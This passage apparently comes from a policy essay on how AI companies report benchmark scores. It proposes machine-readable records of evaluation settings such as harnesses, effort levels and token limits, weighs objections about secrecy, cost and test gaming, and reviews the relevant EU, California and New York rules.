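If the record were machine-readable, with the same named fields for every run, software could catch mismatches that readers miss. Besides the four items above, the record would need fields for effort level, token and time limits, number of attempts, memory and processor limits, grader, date, and the rule for choosing among several runs. A program could then have flagged the row in OpenAI's launch table that compared Astra in one ARC-AGI-3 harness with its predecessor in another, because the harness fields would differ. It could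 also have flagged that Astra's coding score was the best of several effort levels while its rival's came from only one. Blank fields would show readers what the company had not disclosed.

Companies could also attach a note whenever they revise a score, as Vincent Sunn Chen suggested after the changes to OpenAI's table. The old and new numbers alone don't show why the score changed. When Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell by 10 points and then recovered, readers needed to know which part of the configuration had changed or, if none had, whether the company had rerun the test or corrected a mistake.

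AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Readers could then see how free the evaluator was, but they would still need a record of each run.

### Objections and replies

Most of the settings that move scores are not trade secrets. Customers choose effort levels, token limits and the number of attempts every day. Companies can still object that a full record would give away some secrets. Anthropic mentions computing and training information as commercially sensitive, and a carefully built harness may be valuable too. A company could keep its harness files private and publish a hash of them on launch day. An embedded evaluator could later check that the files still match the hash, and use the run's logs to confirm that those files produced the score.

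Cost is a stronger objection to running extra experiments than to recording settings. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra, covering six effort levels in two harnesses, cost about $358,500 in total. Few evaluators could afford that for every model and benchmark. A second harness at a single effort level would have cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the choice, and a small developer could run it on only a sample of the tasks. Recording the settings of a completed run costs almost nothing, because they had to be specified before the software could start.

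Harnesses also change from week to week, so a description may be out of date before anyone reads it. That seems to be a reason to record the version and date, as Claude Code's short-lived bug in the spring showed. Zhang and colleagues point to a system whose designers separated the harness from the model because assumptions built into harnesses become outdated faster than models improve.

Publishing everything about a test could make it easier to game, because developers could tune their models to its prompts and grader. This is a real problem for independent evaluators, who usually guard against it by keeping questions private. ARC Prize, for example, publishes its code but keeps most of its games private. But gaming is a weak objection to disclosing the settings behind self-reported scores, because the company being tested already knows them all and disclosure would inform only its customers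 and rivals.

Requiring everyone to use one harness, which some people prefer to disclosure, would still suit some models better than others. Another proposed alternative is to add benchmarks until the differences average out, but Zhang and colleagues doubt this would work because the effects of harnesses don't average to zero. If a company's better harness adds 5 points on each of 20 benchmarks, it adds 5 points to the average as well.

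### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, except some open-weight ones, to keep technical documentation that covers testing and evaluation results. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategy, including criteria, metrics and results. The annex doesn't mention harnesses, token budgets or reasoning effort by name.

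The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can read this documentation on request and must keep it confidential. Under Annex XII, companies that build products on a model are entitled to a separate, shorter set of information that doesn't include evaluation results. The public has no right to see the documentation or the Annex XII information.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific about settings. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to test for systemic risks in ways that bring out what a model can really do, for example by adjusting the computing power, harness and tools. They also promise to match the conditions in which they expect people to use the model. These are sensible rules for measuring capability, but they apply to tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, so a company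 can follow them and still publish a coding score without disclosing any settings.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or by other means, including source code. It may use these powers to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when a company's documentation is not enough. In principle, such an evaluation could reveal more of a configuration than any of the voluntary agreements. But the Commission has no general duty to check launch tables, and a customer can't require it to.

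The closest rule in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as fully as they can without revealing those secrets, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't cover scores for coding or office work unless they are part of a risk assessment.

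New York's legislature came closer to requiring replicable tests. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law.
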